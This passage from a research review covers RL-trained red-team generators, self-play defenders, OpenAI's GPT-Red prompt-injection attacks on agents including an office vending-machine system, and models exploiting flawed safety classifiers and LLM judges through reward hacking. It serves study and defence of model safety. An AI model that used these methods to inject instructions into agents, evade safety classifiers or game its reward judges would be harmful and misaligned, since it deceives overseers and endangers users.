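|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between attacks on the same goal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus lowered the success rate by ten points and slightly increased variety. Raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent. At the lower weight, the attacks used documentaries, training courses and consultancy work as well as crime novels, but they all still wrapped the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. Balancing the updates changed very little, since the two kinds of token were already nearly in balance. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to reward different strategies, because the variety is lost in the choice of strategy.

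The co-trained defender, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved unevenly. The table gives the success rate of attacks from four test sets:

| Test set | Before | Co-trained with a 7B generator | Co-trained with a 14B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |

DAN is a collection of prompts that people shared online to make chatbots ignore their rules, and about a quarter of them still worked against the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender struggled with them because its training attacks were so similar. They stopped training once the attack reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender to one narrow style of attack. The stronger generator produced a safer defender, but that defender answered only 88.8%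 of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 99.2%.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, report that attacks stay varied when the defender keeps changing. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both generator and defender with the same weights. As generator, it rewrites seed prompts from a set of 26,000, half harmful and half harmless. The rewriting is meant to make harmful prompts harder to recognise and harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, the model answers each rewritten prompt. In each role, it first writes out reasoning that the other role never sees.

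The generator wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request, and the defender gets the opposite reward. The generator also gets a reward for keeping the seed's original intent, and both roles get one for using the required format.

The opposed rewards allow a theoretical guarantee. Let the classifier's score $r(x,y)$ run from −1 for a harmful reply to 1 for a good one, with 0 for a plain refusal. The defender wants a high score and the generator a low one. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Write $V$ for the average score there. The defender could always refuse and score 0, so $V$ is at least 0. If any single attack gave an average score below $V$, the generator would gain by switching to it. Therefore, for every attack $x$,

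$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;\ge\; V \;\ge\; 0$$

The guarantee covers only the classifier's score, so a defender can be at equilibrium and still give a harmful reply that the classifier scores as safe. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach equilibrium. The additional rewards also mean that the game used in training isn't exactly the one in the proof.

The self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied, by embedding distance, than those of a generator trained against a fixed defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3% of the fixed-defender attacks used the same tactic, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The fixed-defender generator had also drifted from its instructions, and only about 60% of its attacks kept the seed's intent. The self-play attacks were much less predictable to the original model, with a perplexity of 24.7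 against 8.6. The paper treats this as evidence of novelty, but clumsy text would raise perplexity too.

### Why the reports on variety differ

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured narrowing with a fixed target, which agrees with Self-RedTeam's comparison. Self-RedTeam's results conflict with Tava's, in which a changing defender seemed only to delay the narrowing.

One likely reason is how much the defender changed. Tava's defender received only brief updates, and attacks that worked in one round tended to work in the next. Self-RedTeam trains both roles continuously, so a successful attack has less time to spread before the defender learns to resist it.

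Hidden reasoning also seems to matter. Self-play without it produced the least varied attacks in the comparison, less varied even than those from the generator trained against a fixed defender, so updating the defender was not enough by itself to increase variety. Hidden reasoning may let the generator consider several approaches before it commits to an opening, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

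Self-RedTeam also uses far more goals, drawing on 26,000 seeds, while Bullwinkel and colleagues and Tava trained on a few hundred goals from AdvBench. Tava compared attacks on the same goal, whereas comparing attacks across different seeds partly measures how closely the generator follows its seeds. A generator rewarded for following its seeds looks varied by that measure even if it uses the same trick each time, and one that ignores them looks narrow. The sorting into tactics is less affected by this problem, so it is the stronger evidence for self-play.

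There is little evidence for the expectation that more varied attacks produce a more robust defender. For a 14-billion-parameter model, self-play cut the success rate of the DAN prompts from 21.7% to 4.0% with hidden reasoning and to 8.2% without it. The second version removed the defender's reasoning as well as the generator's, so the generator's variety may not explain the gap. For the 7-billion-parameter model that both teams used, Liu, Jiang and colleagues report 22.2% for their self-play method, close to AdvGRPO's 25.7%. Bullwinkel and colleagues give 36.6% for that self-play method, a figure they took from a third team's paper. Whichever figure is right, the more varied generator did not clearly produce the better defender.

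Training a defender against an attack generator that is also being updated helps more than training it on a fixed set of attacks. A 14-billion-parameter defender trained only on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful replies in training, but attacks from WildJailbreak still worked on it 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for a defender trained by self-play.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also attacked their trained defenders with three methods that adapt to the target model. Against the 7-billion-parameter defender, the success rate of a method that refines a single prompt fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, and that of a method that optimises prompts fell from 55.5% to 33.6%. The success rate of a method that plans over several messages fell only from 88% to 80%. Each round of self-play was a single exchange, so the defender was not trained against attacks that build up over a conversation.

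### Self-play at OpenAI

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea with far more computing power. They started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. They describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

Most of the training concerns planted instructions. The software chooses a task for the defender, picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result, email or file, and gives the generator a goal. The generator can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

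The team wanted general, diverse and valid attacks, and achieved generality and diversity largely by training against many defenders. Early generators trained against only one defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. With nine defenders, an attack found against one model often failed against the others, so the generator had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Those nine were frozen, so varied targets can preserve variety in the attacks even when no target changes. The evidence that the final GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is the researchers' own reading of them.

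To test how well GPT-Red generalises, the team had it attack an AI system that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item, got a new item ordered and sold for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

Validity guards against false successes that neither the target nor the classifier causes. A real outsider might control the text of one web page but not the search tool that delivers it. If the test lets the generator edit more than the page, the generator can earn a reward by changing parts of the exchange that no outsider could reach. The target misbehaves and the classifier correctly flags it, but the weakness would not exist in real use. Wallace and colleagues report many ways a generator can earn rewards like this.

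They limit the generator to one insertion point, and an attack that fails their automatic checks earns nothing, as described earlier. In effect, the reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = v(x)\, s(x,y)$$

where $s$ scores the attack's success and $v$ is 1 for a valid attack and 0 otherwise. For attempts to draw out forbidden content, they also reject attacks that already contain the content and ask only for it in another form, since the reply would tell the attacker nothing new. The team judged its checks highly effective after reading examples, but gives no error rate. Where $v$ depends on a language model, it is one more learned component whose mistakes a generator can find.

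Even checks written as ordinary code had errors. In one training task, the defender's instructions banned certain symbols, and a program checked the reply for them. The generator asked for a reply in a language with a different script, and the program counted that script's ordinary characters as banned symbols. Wallace and colleagues report that their generators commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this.

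OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, keeping the stronger half of them for testing. On those attacks, and on whole datasets and a type of task withheld from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. When GPT-Red attacked it in an unfamiliar set of scenarios and could test drafts, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that used an especially effective pattern, imitating the target's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may account for only part of the gain. All of these figures come from OpenAI. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so a generator trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

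### When the defender exploits the classifier

Training the defender exposes the classifier to a second optimiser. With $r$ as the classifier's probability of harm and $h$ as a careful reviewer's verdict, a defender rewarded with $1-r$ earns on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-r\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[1-h\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[r-h\right]$$

The first term on the right rewards the defender for being safe, and the second rewards it for harmful replies that the classifier scores too low. A falling attack success rate during co-training could therefore mean that the defender has become safer or that its harmful replies have become harder to recognise. The generator gains from the classifier's false positives.

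Bullwinkel and colleagues added a rule that gives the defender no reward if the goal is in English but more than 30% of the letters in its reply are not from the Latin alphabet, because changing language would otherwise be an easy way to evade the judge. Another rule sets the generator's score for its own message to zero when that message answers the harmful goal itself instead of asking the defender to. The generator often did this in training with several messages. This rule does not change the generator's larger, separate reward for the defender's reply.

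Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained one version of Self-RedTeam's defender with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and graded it with the original one, WildGuard. They also used separate judges for attacks that adapt to the defender. Attack success fell under all of them. Judges can share blind spots, but a defender that had only learned to fool one classifier should have done worse under the others. These results don't show whether the generator's successes were real, and some may still be false positives.

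### Repairing the classifier

In the experiments above, researchers mostly worked on repairing the target or defender. When the scoring was at fault, they wrote a rule or switched to another classifier. Replacing WildGuard with Qwen3Guard had a modest effect on Self-RedTeam. Against the 7-billion-parameter defender, the success rate of adversarial prompts fell from 16.1% to 14.2% on HarmBench and from 48.9% to 44.1% on WildJailbreak. The defender also answered slightly fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 94.9% instead of 96.0%.

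A more direct repair is to train the classifier on the generator's false successes. Reviewers label a sample of the replies that earned high rewards, and the developer retrains the classifier on the corrected labels, then trains a generator again with the new reward. DuoGuard, a 2025 system that Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe, similarly alternates between training an attack generator and a safety classifier, but its classifier is also the model that the generator attacks.

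Updating the classifier can improve the search even if some of its errors remain. In the earlier example, an untrained generator wrote 100 false successes and 9 real ones per 100,000 attacks, so 8% of its successes were real. If the false ones fall into three families of 70, 25 and 5, correcting the classifier on the largest family raises the real share to 23%, and correcting it on the next raises it to 64%. Five false successes remain, but the 9 real ones are now the most common kind, so a generator that narrows to the kind of success it finds most often will probably narrow to real ones.

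Each correction requires a new training run. By the end of the first run, nearly all the successes would come from the family of 70, and a reviewer might never see the other two. The labels also have to include harmful replies in the same style. If a classifier marks the stock phrase "this question makes no sense" as toxic, and the developer adds a thousand harmless examples of it but no harmful ones, the classifier may learn that any reply with that phrase is safe. The correction would then replace a false positive with a false negative, which would not appear in the generator's log of successes.

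A repaired classifier, like a repaired target, needs to be tested on attacks from a new source. Yun and colleagues' targets resisted nearly all attacks from the method that had supplied their training data, including when that method was plain reinforcement learning, but as many as 55% of the attacks from a different search succeeded, averaged over the four targets. High accuracy on errors the developer has already collected would be just as uninformative about a repaired classifier. A better test is to train a new generator from scratch against the repaired classifier, have people who didn't supply the labels for the repair check its successes, and measure the share that are real failures.

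## Which weaknesses the search reaches and which it misses

A developer who repairs a classifier and trains a new generator against it may find no more false successes. This is reassuring only to the extent that the generator could have found any that remain. It learns only from attacks it writes, can exploit only replies the target can write, and starts from a model that strongly favours some kinds of text.

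### Attacks that the generator never writes

Each of Tava's runs produced 36,864 attacks, in 24 rounds of 1,536. Suppose that one family of attacks always succeeds, but that the generator has only a one-in-a-million chance of writing such an attack on each try. The chance that the family appears at least once in the whole run is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{36{,}864} \approx 3.6\%$$

Tava's updates used at most 512 attacks from each round, so the chance that one of these attacks affects the weights is about 1.2%. The generator would have to write about three million attacks, the equivalent of 81 such runs, for a 95% chance of producing at least one.

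This calculation assumes that the probability stays at one in a million, but partial credit can raise it. Suppose a successful attack needs three features. If the generator includes each one independently in one attack out of 100, all three occur together in one out of a million. If the classifier gives a slightly higher score for each feature, training has about 369 examples of each to learn from and can make them common one at a time. If only the full combination scores above zero, the chance of finding it is still 3.6%.

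Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter generator of attack prompts. Its success rate against GPT-4.1 on the AdvBench test goals rose from 0% before training to 79.1% afterwards. Besides a score for the target's reply, the generator received graded scores for its prompt and its reasoning. The reasoning score was near zero at first because the generator kept recognising the task as hostile and holding back, but the score rose after about ten steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that graded scores let the generator learn while successful attacks are still rare.

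A generator can also reach unlikely attacks by revising its drafts. Wallace and colleagues tested this using a model with no further training as the attacker. For the same number of queries, revising one attack after seeing the target's responses worked better than making independent attempts, especially with many queries.

### Predicting which weakness comes first

A model rarely learns to exploit a weakness from one lucky success. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many successes it takes in a model not trained to attack anything. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its only reward came from another language model, the judge, which compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges wrongly accept some worthless answers, like a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct.

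Before training, the team measured how often the model wrote each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two to get what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers of a given kind, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a kind that makes up 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time would earn about three rewards per step.

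Without help, only 19 of the model's 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds of worthless answer. At that rate, these answers would earn about eight rewards in a 300-step run even if the judge accepted all of them. In the runs where exploitation occurred, the first kind to take over had earned between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. The model did not exploit the most vulnerable judge in any of three runs without help, although the judge's weaknesses were present throughout.

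Lyu and colleagues therefore made worthless answers more common by adding them to an earlier round of supervised training. Twelve of the 33 main runs that started this way led to exploitation. The kind of worthless answer with the highest exposure took over first in all 12. The kind the judge accepted most often took over first in only six, and the kind the model wrote most often did so in two.

If red-team generators follow the same rule, they will tend to settle first on weaknesses that they already write about often and that score well. They would settle on a milder weakness on a subject they raise constantly before a severe one on a subject they rarely raise. Exposure, meaning how often the model writes a kind of output, predicts only which kind takes over first. In several runs, another kind that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first, but only if the model was still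 writing it.

The model exploited the vulnerable judges only on hard problems. Early in training, those judges accepted only 19% to 23% of its answers to these problems, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems. A generator attacking a well-defended target also succeeds rarely, so each success has a large advantage, whether it is a real failure or a classifier error.

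### Errors that only the target can trigger

The mathematics model's answer goes directly to the judge. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that 88% of the wrong answers that an unprotected judge accepted were empty.

A red-team generator usually can't do this, because the classifier scores the target's reply. Let $E$ be a set of harmless replies that the classifier wrongly marks as harmful. With scores between 0 and 1, the average reward that attack $x$ can earn through this error is at most

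$$\sum_{y \in E} q(y \mid x)$$

which is the probability that the target answers $x$ with one of those replies. Suppose a classifier gives random strings of letters a score of 1, but the best attack gets the target to write one only 1% of the time. That error is worth at most 0.01, so a generator would do better with an attack that causes a real failure 5% of the time.

The generator finds the classifier errors that the target's usual responses trigger. Most of the false successes that Hong and colleagues printed came from one stock explanation that their target gave for odd questions. A target with a different stock explanation might have exposed a different error instead.

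A generator may find no classifier errors through a particular target model, but errors can still appear if the developer then trains that target on the same classifier's score. The target now writes the scored text itself, and training can push it towards replies that no attack had drawn out, including ones the classifier misjudges. In co-training, the defender is trained on the classifier's score from the start.

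The generator can sometimes raise its score through its own text without exposing a weakness in the target. An attack can ask the target to repeat or translate a passage, so that the classifier scores content the generator supplied. This is one reason Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content. Many classifiers also read the attack for context, so its wording may influence the score directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues add scores for the prompt and the reasoning, both of which the generator writes, so it can exploit errors in those scores as easily as errors in a mathematics judge.

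### Where the starting model leads

Gradient-based search is another way to attack a language model. It calculates how each token of a prompt affects the model's output and swaps tokens to make a harmful reply more likely. The method needs access to the model's weights, and Perez and colleagues note that it often produces unintelligible strings. A language model almost never writes such strings. If it gives each of ten tokens a probability of one in 10,000, the whole string has a probability of $10^{-40}$. A KL penalty keeps the generator's probabilities close to the reference model's, so the generator is similarly unlikely to write them.

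Reinforcement learning and gradient-based search therefore explore largely different text. Perez and colleagues wanted fluent attacks because they resemble what users might type, and because groups of them reveal systematic faults, such as a chatbot going along with unethical premises. Deliberate attackers don't need to write fluently, however, so a fluent generator's failure to find attacks is only weak evidence that a model resists nonsense strings. Wallace and colleagues, who point out that gradient-based attacks often transfer poorly to new models, treat the two approaches as complementary.

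People and generators also find different failures. Of the 100 noun phrases most likely to mark the chatbot's replies as offensive in the 2022 experiment, 37 did not occur in the human-made dataset, partly because the generator had asked half a million questions. Human testers wrote offensive questions far more often than the generator did. Perez and colleagues advise looking at small groups of failures, because a failure that a generator finds only a few times may be common in actual use.

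A larger generator doesn't necessarily find more. With the same one-line prompt and no training, Perez and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter generator drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, against 3.7% for the one with 280 billion, and its questions were more varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared trained generators of different sizes, all attacking GPT-4.1 and graded by the same classifier. They included SEMA, a method whose generator writes all its messages in advance instead of responding to the target's replies:

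| Method | Parameters | Success on AdvBench | Success on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO, one message | 7 billion | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| AdvGRPO, one message | 14 billion | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| AdvGRPO, several messages | 7 billion | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| AdvGRPO, several messages | 14 billion | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| SEMA | 3 billion | 92.3% | 80.5% |
| SEMA | 14 billion | 92.5% | 84.5% |

SEMA and AdvGRPO both trained on goals from AdvBench, where model size made almost no difference once the generator could send several messages. Size made some difference on HarmBench, whose goals were not used in training. SEMA did slightly better on AdvBench, and AdvGRPO did slightly better on HarmBench. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a generator that writes every message in advance overfits to strategies that suit its training goals.

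These results seem to conflict with *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), which covers more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. In that study, more capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. But its attacks imitated human red-teamers, while the generators in the table were trained for their task with a reward. Training may make up for lower general capability, at least against GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old when Bullwinkel and colleagues published their results.

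### Whether separate searches agree

Two generators that each succeed 90% of the time may have found the same weakness or two different ones. The repair tests by Yun and colleagues showed that some methods find far more weaknesses than others. Kwon and colleagues use a similar test, in which they train the target to give one standard refusal to every attack from a given method.

*AutoPI* (2026), which studies instructions planted in the text that AI agents read, gives a clear example of a search missing a weakness it could have found. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of the test scenarios, but withstood an attacker limited to one known technique in only 36%. The limited attacker therefore succeeded in at least 40% of the scenarios where the general one had failed. The general attacker could have used the same technique, but apparently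 divided its attempts among several.

A defence can also lower the attack success rate while leaving most weaknesses in place. *AutoPI* compares three defences. PI-Guard reduced the success rate most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct weaknesses, fewer than another defence did. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

Repeated runs of the same method can also find different attacks. Casper and colleagues independently trained two generators against GPT-2 XL with the same classifiers. The five attacks printed from one run are about what men and women say to each other, and the five from the other are mostly about gay men and the police. Tava's three runs also ended with different mixes of attack families. This is little evidence, but it suggests that a single run finds only some of the attacks the method can find.

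*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) applied Go-Explore, a search method that returns to promising situations and explores onward from them, to an AI agent with access to tools. One three-minute search found five real attacks, all involving writing files. Three one-minute searches found only three, but one involved sending email. The results show why the number of attacks is a poor measure of the number of weaknesses, but the counts are too small to show which approach is better, and this search does not train a generator.

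Different searches sometimes find the same weakness. GPT-Red learned to imitate the target's reasoning, and Wallace and colleagues note that another research team discovered the same attack at about the same time. Attacks tailored to one defender often failed on others, so searches are more likely to find the same weakness when many models share it.

There are still few systematic comparisons. *RedRFT* (2025) provides a common framework for training red-team generators with different reinforcement-learning methods, which should make it easier to compare them on the same target and classifier.

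### Why an empty search is weak evidence

Perez and colleagues asked their chatbot 100,000 generated questions about home addresses. Only one reply matched their address pattern, and that address seemed to be invented, so they concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out real addresses.

If none of 100,000 independent replies contains a real address, the true rate is probably below three in 100,000. That limit applies only to questions from the same generator and to addresses that the pattern recognises. The pattern matched a number followed by the name of a listed city, so it would miss an address with only a street. The limit also doesn't cover someone who asks about a particular person by name. Perez and colleagues say that finding nothing is evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested.

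The more likely a search is to find a weakness that exists, the more it should reassure a developer when it finds nothing. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain weakness exists. If the search would find an existing weakness 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 5%. If the search has the 3.6% chance in the earlier example, the probability falls only to 49%, however many attacks the generator wrote.

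Searches have missed weaknesses that researchers knew were there. In one experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero*, a 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on the score of a judge with a known flaw but never found the flaw. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, searches aimed specifically at shell commands, which let an agent run programs on a computer, found no shell-command attacks in two minutes. A search that used a different rule for recognising situations it had already visited found two.

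A red team can estimate a search's chance of success by planting a weakness. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted any answer lacking the required formatting, and their model was exploiting the flaw by step 150. A red team could similarly train a copy of the target to fail on a certain kind of request, then count how many generators find the fault. The result would only apply to weaknesses about as easy to reach as the planted one, so the team would need to plant some that the untrained generator rarely comes near.

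Outside attackers also keep an advantage after any such test, because they need only one attack that works and don't have to start from the developer's generator, reward or list of goals.

### Models trained on a learned reward for other work

Developers also use learned rewards to train models to answer questions, write code and solve problems. Results from red-team generators suggest that these models could find errors in their rewards too. The generators needed only scores, and the one that Hong and colleagues trained had just 137 million parameters.

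A red-team generator is trained only to attack, whereas a problem-solving model can earn its reward by answering correctly. However, the update rule treats a reward for a correct answer the same as a reward given by a judge's mistake. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary questions with a 72-billion-parameter judge. Training collapsed, which led the team to look for short, empty phrases that judges accept as answers. Because nobody had asked the model to attack anything, this is more direct evidence than any red-team experiment that ordinary training can lead a model to exploit a judge's mistakes.

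In *AdvJudge-Zero*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics solved more problems than a smaller one and exploited the judge less, though three runs still produced 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers that the judge accepted. Lyu and colleagues' results on hard and easy problems fit this pattern and suggest that exploitation is most likely when training pushes a model beyond what it can already do.

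Red-team generators also write short, free text, often a single question, and some trainers reward them for novelty. They can try a wide range of odd text with little compute. A model that solves mathematics problems has a narrower task, which is probably why the one in Lyu's experiments almost never wrote worthless answers without help. An exploit that requires many correct steps in a long task should be rarer still. But a long expected answer offers little protection when the exploit itself is short, as with the empty answers.

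Commercial training runs are also far larger than these experiments. With 100 times as many answers per step, the worthless answers in Lyu's unaided model could have an exposure of about 2.8 if the judge accepted them all. The lowest exposure at which any kind took over in the main runs was 1.92. This comparison assumes that the number of rewarded answers matters more than their share of the batch, which the experiments did not test.

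Many red-team generators faced weak classifiers, such as small models trained to spot offensive language, but stronger judges make mistakes too. Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had recorded false successes. The 72-billion-parameter judge was also far larger than the model it was used to train.

Some judges are much harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation of xVerify, a judge with only half a billion parameters. It accepted each tested kind of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one.

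*Red-Bandit* (2025) offers some evidence that training on a classifier's score need not lead to exploiting the classifier's flaws. It trained its generators with Llama Guard as the reward and found no evidence of reward hacking. Their attacks also had high success rates under a keyword check and the HarmBench classifier, which suggests that many of the successes are real, though a minority could be false.

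The red-team experiments may understate the risk for other models in one respect, because a problem-solving model writes the text that the judge reads, with no target model in between. Lyu and colleagues' measure lets developers check for this risk before training by sampling the model and testing the judge. It covers only the kinds of worthless answer that someone has thought to list, and they warn that larger models may find others.
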